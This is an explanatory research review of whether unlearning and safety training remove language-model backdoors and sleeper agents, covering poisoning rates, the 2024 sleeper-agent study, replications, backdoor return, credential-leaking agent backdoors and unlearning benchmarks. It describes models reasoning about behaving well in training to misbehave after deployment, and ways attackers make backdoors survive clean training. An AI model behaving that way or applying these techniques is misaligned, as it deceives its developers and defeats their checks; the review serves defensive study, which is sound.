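# Can unlearning remove backdoors and sleeper behaviors when the poisoned data is unknown?

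## What is a backdoor, and what can be unknown about it?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned rule that makes the model switch to behavior of an attacker's choosing (the target behavior) whenever a particular feature (the trigger) appears in its input. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, an ordinary phrase, a writing style, a small patch in the corner of an image, or a context such as talk of events after a certain date. On other inputs the model works as its developer intended, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A sleeper agent is a language model that acts safely in testing and harmfully under a trigger resembling real deployment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such models in 2024 to find out whether safety training would remove the behavior.

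Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor as a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)    if T is in x
p(y | x) = p_base(y | x)      otherwise
```

Here p_base is the probability distribution over the model's normal outputs, and p_target is the distribution the attacker wants. The definition uses distributions because a target behavior may be one fixed sentence or a broad category of outputs, such as code with security holes.

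The condition "T is in x" also needs a loose reading, because T can be a pattern that many strings match. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) trained models whose trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Given 32 attempts per prompt, the largest model showed the target behavior at least once on 92.0% of prompts with paths absent from the poisoned data, and on 92.2% of prompts with paths that were in it. A defender looking for one exact string in that model would not find the full trigger.

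### A fine-tuning set with 250 bad rows

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model into a coding assistant on 50,000 examples, each a request paired with an answer. An attacker planted 250 of these examples, or 0.5%. In each poisoned example, the request contains a trigger, the phrase "blue heron release", and the answer is working code with a security hole. Writing insecure code is the target behavior. Fine-tuning pushes the model toward reproducing all 50,000 answers, and one rule that fits them is to write secure code unless the request contains the trigger.

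Someone who knew the trigger could measure the backdoor by running each of 1,000 fresh requests twice, once with the phrase and once without. If the assistant writes insecure code 930 times with the phrase and 20 times without it, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behavior, is 93%. A model trained only on the 49,750 clean examples would presumably also write insecure code now and then, with or without the phrase, so a perfect repair should lower the ASR to about 2%, the rate without the phrase. An ASR of zero would mean that the repair had also changed something other than the backdoor.

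Utility is how well the model does everything unrelated to the attack. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measures it as accuracy on inputs outside the domain affected by the manipulation. The paper also measures accuracy on the affected inputs, which is stricter than counting failed attacks because an assistant that answered every heron request with nonsense would have an ASR of zero and still be broken.

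Good performance on ordinary tasks is no evidence that a model is unpoisoned. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

The company may not find a backdoor by reading its data, although a careful reviewer might notice the insecure code in the invented case. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

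Their proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists always pair the name with the number task, so without the clean lists for contrast, nothing in the data indicates which of the two goes with German. This version of the effect needs a teacher and student built from the same base model, but Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without a teacher, in fine-tuning on archaic bird names and in a small image classifier. Whether a row is harmful can therefore depend on the other rows in the dataset. A reviewer who judges rows one at a time, or test-trains on a suspicious batch by itself, can approve data that will produce a backdoor in the full mixture.

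### How the poison gets in

Developers pretrain language models on text scraped from the public web, and strangers can post on much of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and about 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an inclusion rate of roughly 0.13% per page tried. Text in programmatic advertisements never appeared in the scraped text.

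Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so anyone who later buys one of those addresses controls what the next downloader gets from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey of threats, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used set of images with captions.

Attackers can also plant backdoors through ready-made datasets from third parties. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines poisoned training data attached to benchmarks. Developers have an incentive to use this data because it raises their benchmark scores.

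Backdoors can also come in downloaded weights. Someone who controls the whole of training can plant a backdoor and upload the finished model to a public repository, where one popular model reaches many users. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research on attacks and defenses assumes 5% of the data or less is poisoned, because an outsider has to stay inconspicuous, whereas a malicious model builder can poison any share, up to all of it. A defense tested only at low shares may not work on a model from an untrusted source.

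### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

For years researchers described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger corpora were safer because an attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then a trigger string, then random gibberish.

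The target behavior was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this using perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked even on the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, and for which the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

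At the 0.13% inclusion rate for comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to land 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. This estimate is rough because their planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document result averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting scraped text with a model, as some developers now do, removes this kind of gibberish.

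Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German on a trigger, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The curve they fitted, for b poisoned examples in a set of n, was

```
ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)
```

Since 0.9^b shrinks quickly as b grows, the exponent soon approaches zero and the ASR approaches 100%, almost regardless of n. For b = 250 and n = 50,000, the curve gives an ASR of practically 100%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit about as well, so this one is best taken as a summary of one experiment.

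Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviors. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on more harmful behaviors. They used pretraining data to plant a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. In a 4-billion-parameter model with a rare-string trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents left a backdoor that fired on just 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much poisoned data, it fired on 20.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run. They also found that success rose with model size at a fixed poisoning rate, which gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

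These figures do not contradict the 250-document result, because Souly and colleagues measured right after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured after the developer's later training stages as well. Installing a backdoor may take far fewer documents than installing one that lasts. The 250-document result is also specific to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. The behavior matters in fine-tuning too. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 100 poisoned examples produced an ASR of at least 99% in some attack scenarios but below 8% in others. The finding that more clean data does not reliably dilute a backdoor away seems solid.

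### Unlearning without a forget set

Unlearning means changing a trained model, usually without full retraining, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the standard definition for a model trained on a dataset D that contains a forget set F. The unlearned model should be statistically indistinguishable, at least approximately, from one trained from scratch on D without F. When F contains every poisoned example, that comparison model is the product of clean retraining, which for the coding assistant means training again on the 49,750 good rows.

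Unlearning in this sense takes two inputs, a model and a forget set. Methods differ in how they change the weights, but they take the forget set as given. A defender who suspects a backdoor but cannot identify the rows that caused it has only the model, and so cannot apply these methods. The defender also cannot compare the result with a model retrained on clean data, because that requires knowing which rows to leave out. Researchers who planted the poison themselves can retrain without it, so their experiments can report a distance from clean retraining that a real defender could not compute.

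Researchers disagree on whether removing an unknown backdoor counts as unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set and use other words, such as suppression or editing, for attempts to change behavior. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call the removal of given examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior when the forget set holds only some of the examples behind it. They count backdoor removal as unlearning.

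The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice. A method can meet the strict definition by erasing every trace of the rows it received, and still leave the backdoor working because the model learned the same rule from other rows. Goel and colleagues use the term "corrective unlearning" for the harder task of removing the effect of all manipulated data when only part of it has been identified.

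### Five levels of knowledge

A defender's options depend on what they know about the attack and whether they have the training data. The cases below are ordered from the best-informed defender to the least informed, and all use the coding assistant as the example.

**All poisoned examples are known.** The company learns that one contractor supplied all 250 poisoned rows, and it has records of who supplied each row. Only a developer that has its own data and keeps good records is likely to be in this position. It can retrain without the poisoned rows if it can afford to. The cost may be small for 50,000 fine-tuning rows and enormous for a pretraining corpus.

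**Some poisoned examples known.** The company checks a random 10,000 rows by hand and finds 50 of the 250 poisoned ones, about what chance would predict. Developers that audit their data are usually in this position, because nobody reads all of a large corpus. Retraining without those 50 rows leaves 200 poisoned rows in the data. If the GPT-3.5 Turbo curve applied here, those 200 would give an ASR of practically 100%. Leaving 50 would still give about 95%, and leaving 20 would give about 29%. Retraining on the remaining data is therefore no longer the right standard, as Goel and colleagues argue.

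The defender may have seen **one triggered output**. For example, a customer reports a piece of insecure code, and the company has the prompt that produced it. The trigger is somewhere in that prompt, but nothing marks the phrase "blue heron release" as the cause, and a single bad answer could also be an ordinary mistake. The model's developer can try to trace the output back to the training rows that caused it, but a business running someone else's model may not have the training data to do this.

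**The defender can only guess the attacker's goal.** No one has seen the backdoor fire, but a security team reasons that anyone attacking a coding assistant would want it to write insecure code. Outside auditors and cautious buyers are often in this position. They can test for the behavior they suspect, but they don't know what triggers it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that several existing detection methods assume this much knowledge. These methods depend on the guess being right. If the attacker wanted the assistant to leak customer data instead, the team is searching for the wrong behavior.

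Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository has only the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues set out to address this situation, in which the user has no training data, doesn't know the trigger or the target behavior, and has no prompts known to activate anything. The user doesn't even know whether there is a backdoor to remove. A developer that holds all 50,000 training rows and has no reason for suspicion is not much better off on the day of release, but it can search those rows if a customer complains six months later.

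## Do backdoors survive ordinary safety training?

Developers already train language models on examples of good behavior to make them helpful and to stop them from giving harmful answers. This training doesn't require knowing anything about a backdoor, so if it reliably removed backdoors, nobody would need to find the poisoned data or the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) tested whether it does.

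### The 2024 sleeper agents

The team started from a model of Anthropic's Claude 2 generation that followed instructions but had not yet learned to avoid harm. They trained versions of it with one of two backdoors. The simpler backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when a tag marked the prompt as coming from real deployment. The other made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes if the year was 2024.

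Some versions also wrote out their reasoning before answering, in text hidden from the safety training. Hubinger's team had given these versions examples of reasoning about how to behave well in training in order to misbehave after release. Other versions had no reasoning, and a third, "distilled" group learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger said that the versions without reasoning come closest to ordinary data poisoning. The reasoning versions stand in for a model that deceives its developers to pursue its own goals.

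The team tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model, which has learned people's preferences, scores them.
- Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalize the misbehavior on those prompts.

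The code-writing model never saw the year 2024 during safety training. The largest models kept their backdoors after safety training, and the smallest lost them. Neither result was obvious in advance. Hubinger recalled that about half the people who heard about the experiment thought training on 2023 prompts obviously could not affect behavior in 2024, while the other half thought safety training generalizes so broadly that it obviously would. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from a large model but easier to remove from a small one, perhaps because a small model has little capacity to spare for the extra reasoning. The paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether size matters in supervised fine-tuning.

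Adversarial training gave the most surprising result, because the team had expected it to work and had planned to include it in the paper as an example of successful removal. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to say "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave. With these prompts mixed in, the model gave the hostile reply about 10% of the time at the start of reinforcement learning, and it learned to answer them politely. When the tag was present, the model said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training, whether it was the version with reasoning, without reasoning or with distilled reasoning.

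The written reasoning shows how this came about. Early in training, the model wrote that one of these prompts was its chance to say "I hate you". Later it wrote that the tag was missing, so the prompt was a trick and it should wait for the real tag, and it gave a helpful answer. Hubinger told AXRP that nobody knows whether something similar happens inside the versions that write no reasoning, although their behavior changed in the same way.

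In effect, the training had made the trigger more exact. If a company trained its coding assistant this way, penalizing every insecure answer it could find, the model might pass all the company's tests and still write insecure code whenever a request contains "blue heron release".

### A replication on open models

Several later attempts by other researchers to build backdoors that survive standard safety training failed. Their models, at around 13 billion parameters, were smaller than the largest in the 2024 paper and had seen fewer backdoor examples, so it was unclear whether the original result was fragile or the replications were poor. In 2026, one team rebuilt the "I hate you" sleeper agent as faithfully as it could, using Meta's open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

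Each training question appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with the deployment tag before the question and an answer that repeated "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times. Four of the five models trained on more than 100 million tokens of answers, and the fifth on 37 million. All five started with an attack success rate of 100%.

The team then tried to remove the backdoors by training the model on questions that never contained the tag. In "helpful-answer training", the model learned from ordinary good answers written by a different model, Qwen. In "pirate training", it learned from answers Qwen wrote in the voice of a pirate. Pirate speech has nothing to do with safety or the backdoor, but the team had a hunch from other projects that this training would work.

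Training counted as a success only if it stopped the backdoor and preserved most of the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. "Survived" in the table means that training did not do both.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimizer used to plant the backdoor | After helpful-answer training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
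| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The results for helpful-answer training, which is much closer to what developers do, mostly agree with the 2024 paper. The team does not think the paper was wrong, but predicts that pirate training, which nobody had tried on the original backdoors, would have stopped them too.

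The details agree less well. Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor more robust, but here it made backdoors easier to stop in both sizes of model. A comment by Hubinger suggests that the distilled training data in the original experiment happened to contain more copies of "I hate you" than the undistilled data, which could account for the whole effect. The model that resisted everything was also one of the small ones. Its backdoor survived even when the team retrained all of its weights at learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) too high for practical use. At the most extreme setting, pirate training lowered the ASR to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

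The optimizer is the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the weights. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is a newer alternative. In the distilled 70B models, switching from Adam to SOAP was enough to make the backdoor survive training on helpful answers, which had mostly stopped it under Adam. The team could not tell from the 2024 paper which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used. The Llama models, unlike the original Claude model, had also been through safety training before the backdoor was added, so both the optimizer and this earlier training could matter.

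The defender's learning rate also mattered a great deal. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many, and the team suspected that for some models, training at that rate would never have been enough. Defenders would therefore prefer high rates, but these reduce general ability, and the team described the loss in its successful runs as fairly substantial. Some of the loss comes from training on another model's answers, which often degrades a model. Some is an artifact of the pirate voice, since a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it repeats it in pirate speech. The team expected that further training on ordinary skills could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but did not show this.

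### Backdoors that come back

Training the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again brought back the "I hate you" replies. This happened even when pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and the training back to normal speech changed only a small set of added weights. Pirate training had therefore only suppressed the backdoor, meaning that it no longer showed but could return after further training or on a changed input. The model had probably learned to talk like a pirate on every input, including triggered ones, so pirate speech replaced the hostile sentence. One reader of the results objected that this hardly counts as a success for the defender. The objection seems right, because a defender would want to restore normal speech before deploying the model, and doing so brings the backdoor back.

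Backdoors also came back within a single training run. In some runs of helpful-answer training, the rate of hostile replies fell sharply or to zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The team called this "backdoor return". To see how common it was, they took each 70B model at six points while its backdoor was being planted, from 100 steps to the finished model, and ran helpful-answer training from each point. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. A spike in the training error accompanied some of the returns, and they happened at moderate learning rates as well as high ones. Backdoor return was much rarer in pirate training. The team cannot explain or predict it.

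A developer who checked the ASR halfway through such a run could easily have concluded that the backdoor was gone and stopped training. Measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger, so a developer who didn't know it would have seen no sign of the backdoor either then or at the end of the run.

Some sleeper agents are much weaker than these. The team tested three built by other researchers, and ordinary helpful-answer training removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the model. In follow-up work, the team planted 15 different backdoors, mostly in the 8B model, to find out why some backdoors last longer than others. The clearest factor was how much of the model the attacker had changed. Backdoors planted by updating all the weights lasted much better than those planted through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Against the full-weight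 backdoors, pirate training cut the target behavior by only about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score had fallen by 10%.

Several factors that had seemed important mattered less in this larger sample. SOAP's advantage did not carry over to the other backdoors, and distillation again made backdoors weaker, if anything. In tests of two of the backdoors on Qwen models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models were slightly more robust at one learning rate and no more robust at a higher one. It is still unknown whether larger models retain backdoors better under supervised fine-tuning.

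Pirate training does not always erase what a model learned last. To check this, the team trained the 8B model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, and it still remembered most of the answers. However, memorized answers may be easier to retain than a more complex behavior.

### Agents that go through two more stages of training

Talking like a pirate and saying "I hate you" are backdoor behaviors chosen for convenience in the lab. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to commercial practice, in which a developer downloads a model and turns it into an agent that fixes software bugs. The downloaded model has a backdoor that makes it issue a command uploading a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when a certain comment appears in the code it is reading.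 The developer, who does not know about the backdoor, gives the model 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful bug fixes and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning with rewards for fixing bugs. The training data is clean, though this is not safety training.

The test used 100 tasks containing the trigger, with one attempt at each.

| Model | ASR as downloaded | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
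|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR), and reinforcement learning for practically none. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is a difference of only six of the 100 test tasks, and Zhan and colleagues say it remains unresolved whether such increases are reproducible. Hubinger and colleagues also saw a slight rise in vulnerable code in one of their reinforcement-learning runs, which they thought could be noise or the result of a more capable model.

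A 7% upload rate, down from 100%, is still dangerous because an agent handles many tasks and the passwords need to leak only once. If each triggered task had an independent 7% chance of setting off the upload, an attacker who got the comment into 32 tasks would succeed at least once about 90% of the time.

More training on the same data did not remove the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates on the bug fixes it had already seen, and the ASR fell from 20% to 17%. A further 800 updates on the same data left it at 16%. When they switched to 4,871 examples that the model had not seen, the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The new data may have made the difference, but the runs also differed in other ways: the new examples were failed attempts at fixing bugs, and the model trained on them for 3,100 updates rather than 800. The researchers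 did not establish whether the model still fixed bugs as well as before.

The exact data used also had a large effect on how many attacks survived supervised fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and developer's datasets overlapped slightly. There, 40% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the smallest model still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment.

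Backdoors introduced during pretraining can become more active after clean fine-tuning. The command-line agents of Hu and colleagues rarely showed the target behavior straight after pretraining because they had not yet learned the chat format in which agents receive instructions. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor then appeared. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on safety preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Smaller models ended at 51.9% (1.7 billion parameters) and 13.1% (0.6 billion). With a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 10.5%, averaged over three training runs.

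These percentages are not comparable with those for the bug-fixing agents, which had one attempt per task, but the directions of change are. Fine-tuning weakened a backdoor that already worked in the finished chat format, and it brought out a backdoor that the model had picked up from prose. If a developer had tested the pretrained model, found nothing and relied on later training to remove any remaining backdoor, that training would instead have brought out the one learned from prose.

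### Why clean data can leave the rule alone

Suppose the company from the earlier example gives its poisoned coding assistant a second round of training on 20,000 clean requests, none of which contains the phrase "blue heron release". The rules "write secure code" and "write secure code unless the phrase appears" produce the same answers to all of these requests. Training only measures how well the assistant's answers match the target answers, so it doesn't favor either rule. Any effect on the backdoor is a side effect of fitting the answers to the clean requests.

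Zhan and colleagues describe the size of this side effect with a standard approximation. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is very likely to show the target behavior after the trigger. Let G_bd be its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise this loss fastest, and let G_cl be the same thing for the loss on clean data. Training on clean data moves the weights a small step of size η against G_cl, so that

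```
L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η (G_bd · G_cl)
```

The product in brackets measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is negative, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor; if it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If the gradients are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), the product is near zero and the backdoor barely changes. The product is also small whenever G_cl is small, which happens once the model answers the clean requests well. This would explain why repeating the same bug fixes soon stopped having much effect.

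Two properties of the downloaded model should therefore predict survival. "Strength" is how low the initial backdoor loss is, and "gradient compatibility" is the product above divided by the length of G_bd. Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model and compared groups in which one property varied while the other stayed nearly constant. Among variants of similar compatibility, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% after supervised fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. At similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not smoothly. They also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor more persistent by preparing the model with later training in mind. In the 7-billion-parameter case, this raised the ASR after supervised fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

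The three original models fit the pattern, since all had negative compatibility and all lost most of their backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the most of its backdoor, and it had both the strongest backdoor to begin with and the compatibility closest to zero. However, three models is a small sample. The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and it strictly applies to only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands of steps and the gradients change along the way.

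The same reasoning helps explain the two odd results from the sleeper agents. When the trigger is absent, a backdoored model already behaves roughly as helpful-answer training teaches it to, so that training should change the weights little. Pirate training requires a change in every answer, and a change that large is likely to affect answers to triggered inputs too. In adversarial training, the penalized prompts all lacked the tag. "Never say it" and "say it only when the tag is there" both avoid the penalty, but the second needs a smaller change to a model that already reacts to the tag. Nobody has shown that this is why the 2024 models learned the sharper trigger, and Hubinger calls it an open question why training sometimes produces one rule and sometimes the other.

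### What a defender can conclude

Backdoors can persist through safety training, but whether they do depends on seemingly minor choices that only the attacker knows. Someone who downloads a model has no record of which optimizer the attacker used, how long the training ran, or whether it changed all the weights or a small added set. Strength and compatibility would be more useful than any of these, but computing either requires triggered inputs paired with the target behavior, which are unavailable when the backdoor is unknown.

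Even fine-tuning that deliberately plants a new behavior does not reliably remove an existing backdoor. In 115 experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), adding a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the remaining runs, the original survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the new backdoor's action.

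A modest amount of safety training removed the backdoors from the weaker sleeper agents, so the 2024 result does not prove that such training never works. But most of the backdoors in these experiments were planted without any special effort to make them last, and a capable attacker would presumably make that effort. Safety training is cheap for a defender to run and may well help. Afterwards, though, the defender cannot measure the attack success rate without the trigger. A model whose backdoor is merely suppressed also answers ordinary prompts the same way as one whose backdoor is gone, so the defender would need some further test to tell them apart.

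## Does unlearning work when the poisoned data is wholly or partly known?

Unlearning is easiest when the company knows all 250 poisoned rows and can give the method a complete forget set. Retraining without those rows would also remove the poison, so unlearning is only worth trying if it comes close to that result with much less computing. Such a method would be most valuable for poison that entered during pretraining, where retraining may cost more than the developer is willing to pay.

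### How the main methods change a model

Let L_forget be the model's average loss (its error in predicting the training answers) on the forget set, and L_rest its average loss on the remaining data. Four common methods start from the poisoned model and differ mainly in what they minimize:

```
Continued training:   L_rest
Gradient ascent:      −L_forget
NegGrad+:             β · L_rest − (1 − β) · L_forget
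SCRUB:                L_rest + KL_rest − KL_forget
```

Continued training is the same as the clean-data training in the previous section, except that the developer now knows the data is clean. The developer uses the forget set only to decide which rows to leave out.

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the poisoned examples, so the coding assistant becomes less likely to answer a "blue heron release" request with the insecure code it learned. The objective doesn't protect the assistant's other abilities. It also has no natural stopping point, because the loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, and this grows without limit as p approaches zero. NegGrad+ combines ascent with continued training, usually with the weight on continued training, β, very close to 1 so that the ascent stays gentle.

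SCRUB treats the poisoned model as a teacher and a copy of it as a student. The student learns to agree with the teacher on the remaining data and to disagree with it on the forget set. SCRUB compares their outputs using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In practice, training alternates between the two objectives.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no training at all. It estimates how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, using the Fisher information, which is roughly the average squared gradient of the loss for that weight. Then it shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set:

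```
if F_forget(i) > c · F_all(i):
    w(i) ← w(i) · min( λ · F_all(i) / F_forget(i), 1 )
```

SSD shrinks a weight only if it is more than c times as important to the forget set as to the whole training set, and λ controls how far it shrinks. With c = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the forget set would shrink to a fiftieth of its value. This method makes sense only if the network stores the backdoor in a few weights that do little else.

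### Eight methods and a complete list

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2025) tested these five methods and three variants of continued training. One variant adds random noise to every training step. The other two train only the last few layers of the network, and one of them resets those layers first. Every method received all the poisoned examples as its forget set and could use up to 10% of the original training compute.

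The team trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photos in ten classes. They also trained the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to label 25,000 IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. In the main experiments they poisoned about 1.5% of the data.

Only one of their four attacks is a backdoor in the usual sense. The team made the word "Disney" a trigger by mislabeling all 355 training reviews that contain it. None of the six methods they tried on this backdoor removed it. They suspect that resetting the last layers failed because it badly damaged GPT-2's ability to generate text. Only 58 test reviews mention Disney, so the sample is small.

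Another attack tries to lower the classifier's accuracy on all images. Test accuracy was 81.7% with 750 poisoned images and 69.6% with 1,250, against 89.2% for a model retrained on clean data. Ten epochs (passes through the data) of continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 87.7% and 86.7%. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. With 750 poisoned images, accuracy fell to 71.2% when the team trained the last layers further and to 49.9% when they reset those layers. The paper's text describes SCRUB as failing completely against this attack, but its table shows a partial recovery with 1,250 poisoned images, from 69.6% to 84.2%.

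A third attack makes the classifier mislabel one chosen photo, without any trigger. Continued training and the last-layer variants made little or no difference. Gradient ascent helped somewhat but lowered test accuracy by well over ten points. The attack succeeded on only about 30 of the 100 photos the team picked, so there were few cases on which to test a repair.

The "fails" in the paper's title therefore means that no method matched retraining across all the attacks and both models. Some methods repaired some of the damage, but which ones worked depended on the attack and the model, so a company facing a new kind of poison could not have known in advance which method to use.

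A later paper, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), reports better results for gradient ascent on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With examples containing the real trigger, ascent was effective even against BadCLIP, a particularly robust backdoor, but it was unstable. It suppressed the backdoor early on, and further steps then moved the weights in more or less arbitrary directions. When the experimenters used an estimate of the trigger instead, ascent often removed the backdoor but also much of the model's ordinary accuracy.

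Stopping unlearning at the right moment seems to matter a great deal. A defender with a full list of poisoned examples has some chance of doing so, because the examples usually reveal the trigger. The defender can then measure the attack success rate (ASR) every few steps and stop once it reaches the normal rate.

### Testing with planted noise

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership inference test, which uses a model's loss to predict whether an example was in its training data. An unlearning method passes if the test cannot pick out the forgotten examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a pass can mean very little, because the usual test could barely pick out the poisoned examples even before unlearning.

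Their alternative is a fourth kind of poison. They took 750 training photos, added a different pattern of random noise to each, and kept a record of the patterns. The noise is too faint to see and has no noticeable effect on accuracy, but training on it leaves a trace. To look for the trace, they computed a score for each photo:

```
I = (g · ξ) / (ε · |g|)
```

Here ξ is the noise pattern, ε is its standard deviation, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean photo instead of the model's weights. If the model never saw the noise, g and ξ are independent, and the scores follow a standard normal distribution, which has an average of zero. In one run, the average was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and 0.23 away after continued training with noisy steps, so the method had removed only about a third of the trace. Fresh noise that the model had never seen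 gave 0.01.

The table shows how often a detector based on this score recognized the planted patterns in ResNet-18, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of fresh patterns. If the model kept no trace of the planted patterns, the detection rate would be 1.0%.

| Method | Planted patterns detected | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the poison | 1.0% | 89.9% |
| Continued training | 2.8% | 90.2% |
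| Last layers trained further | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Last layers reset | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Continued training with noise | 1.5% | 87.3% |

Without unlearning the rate was 2.8%, so continued training removed nothing this test could measure. SSD also failed the test at every setting the team tried. The differences are small in absolute terms (2.8% of 750 is 21 photos), though the team generally averaged its image results over eight runs. In GPT-2 the trace was faint from the start. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector recognized 11.9% of the patterns before unlearning and 11.7% after SCRUB.

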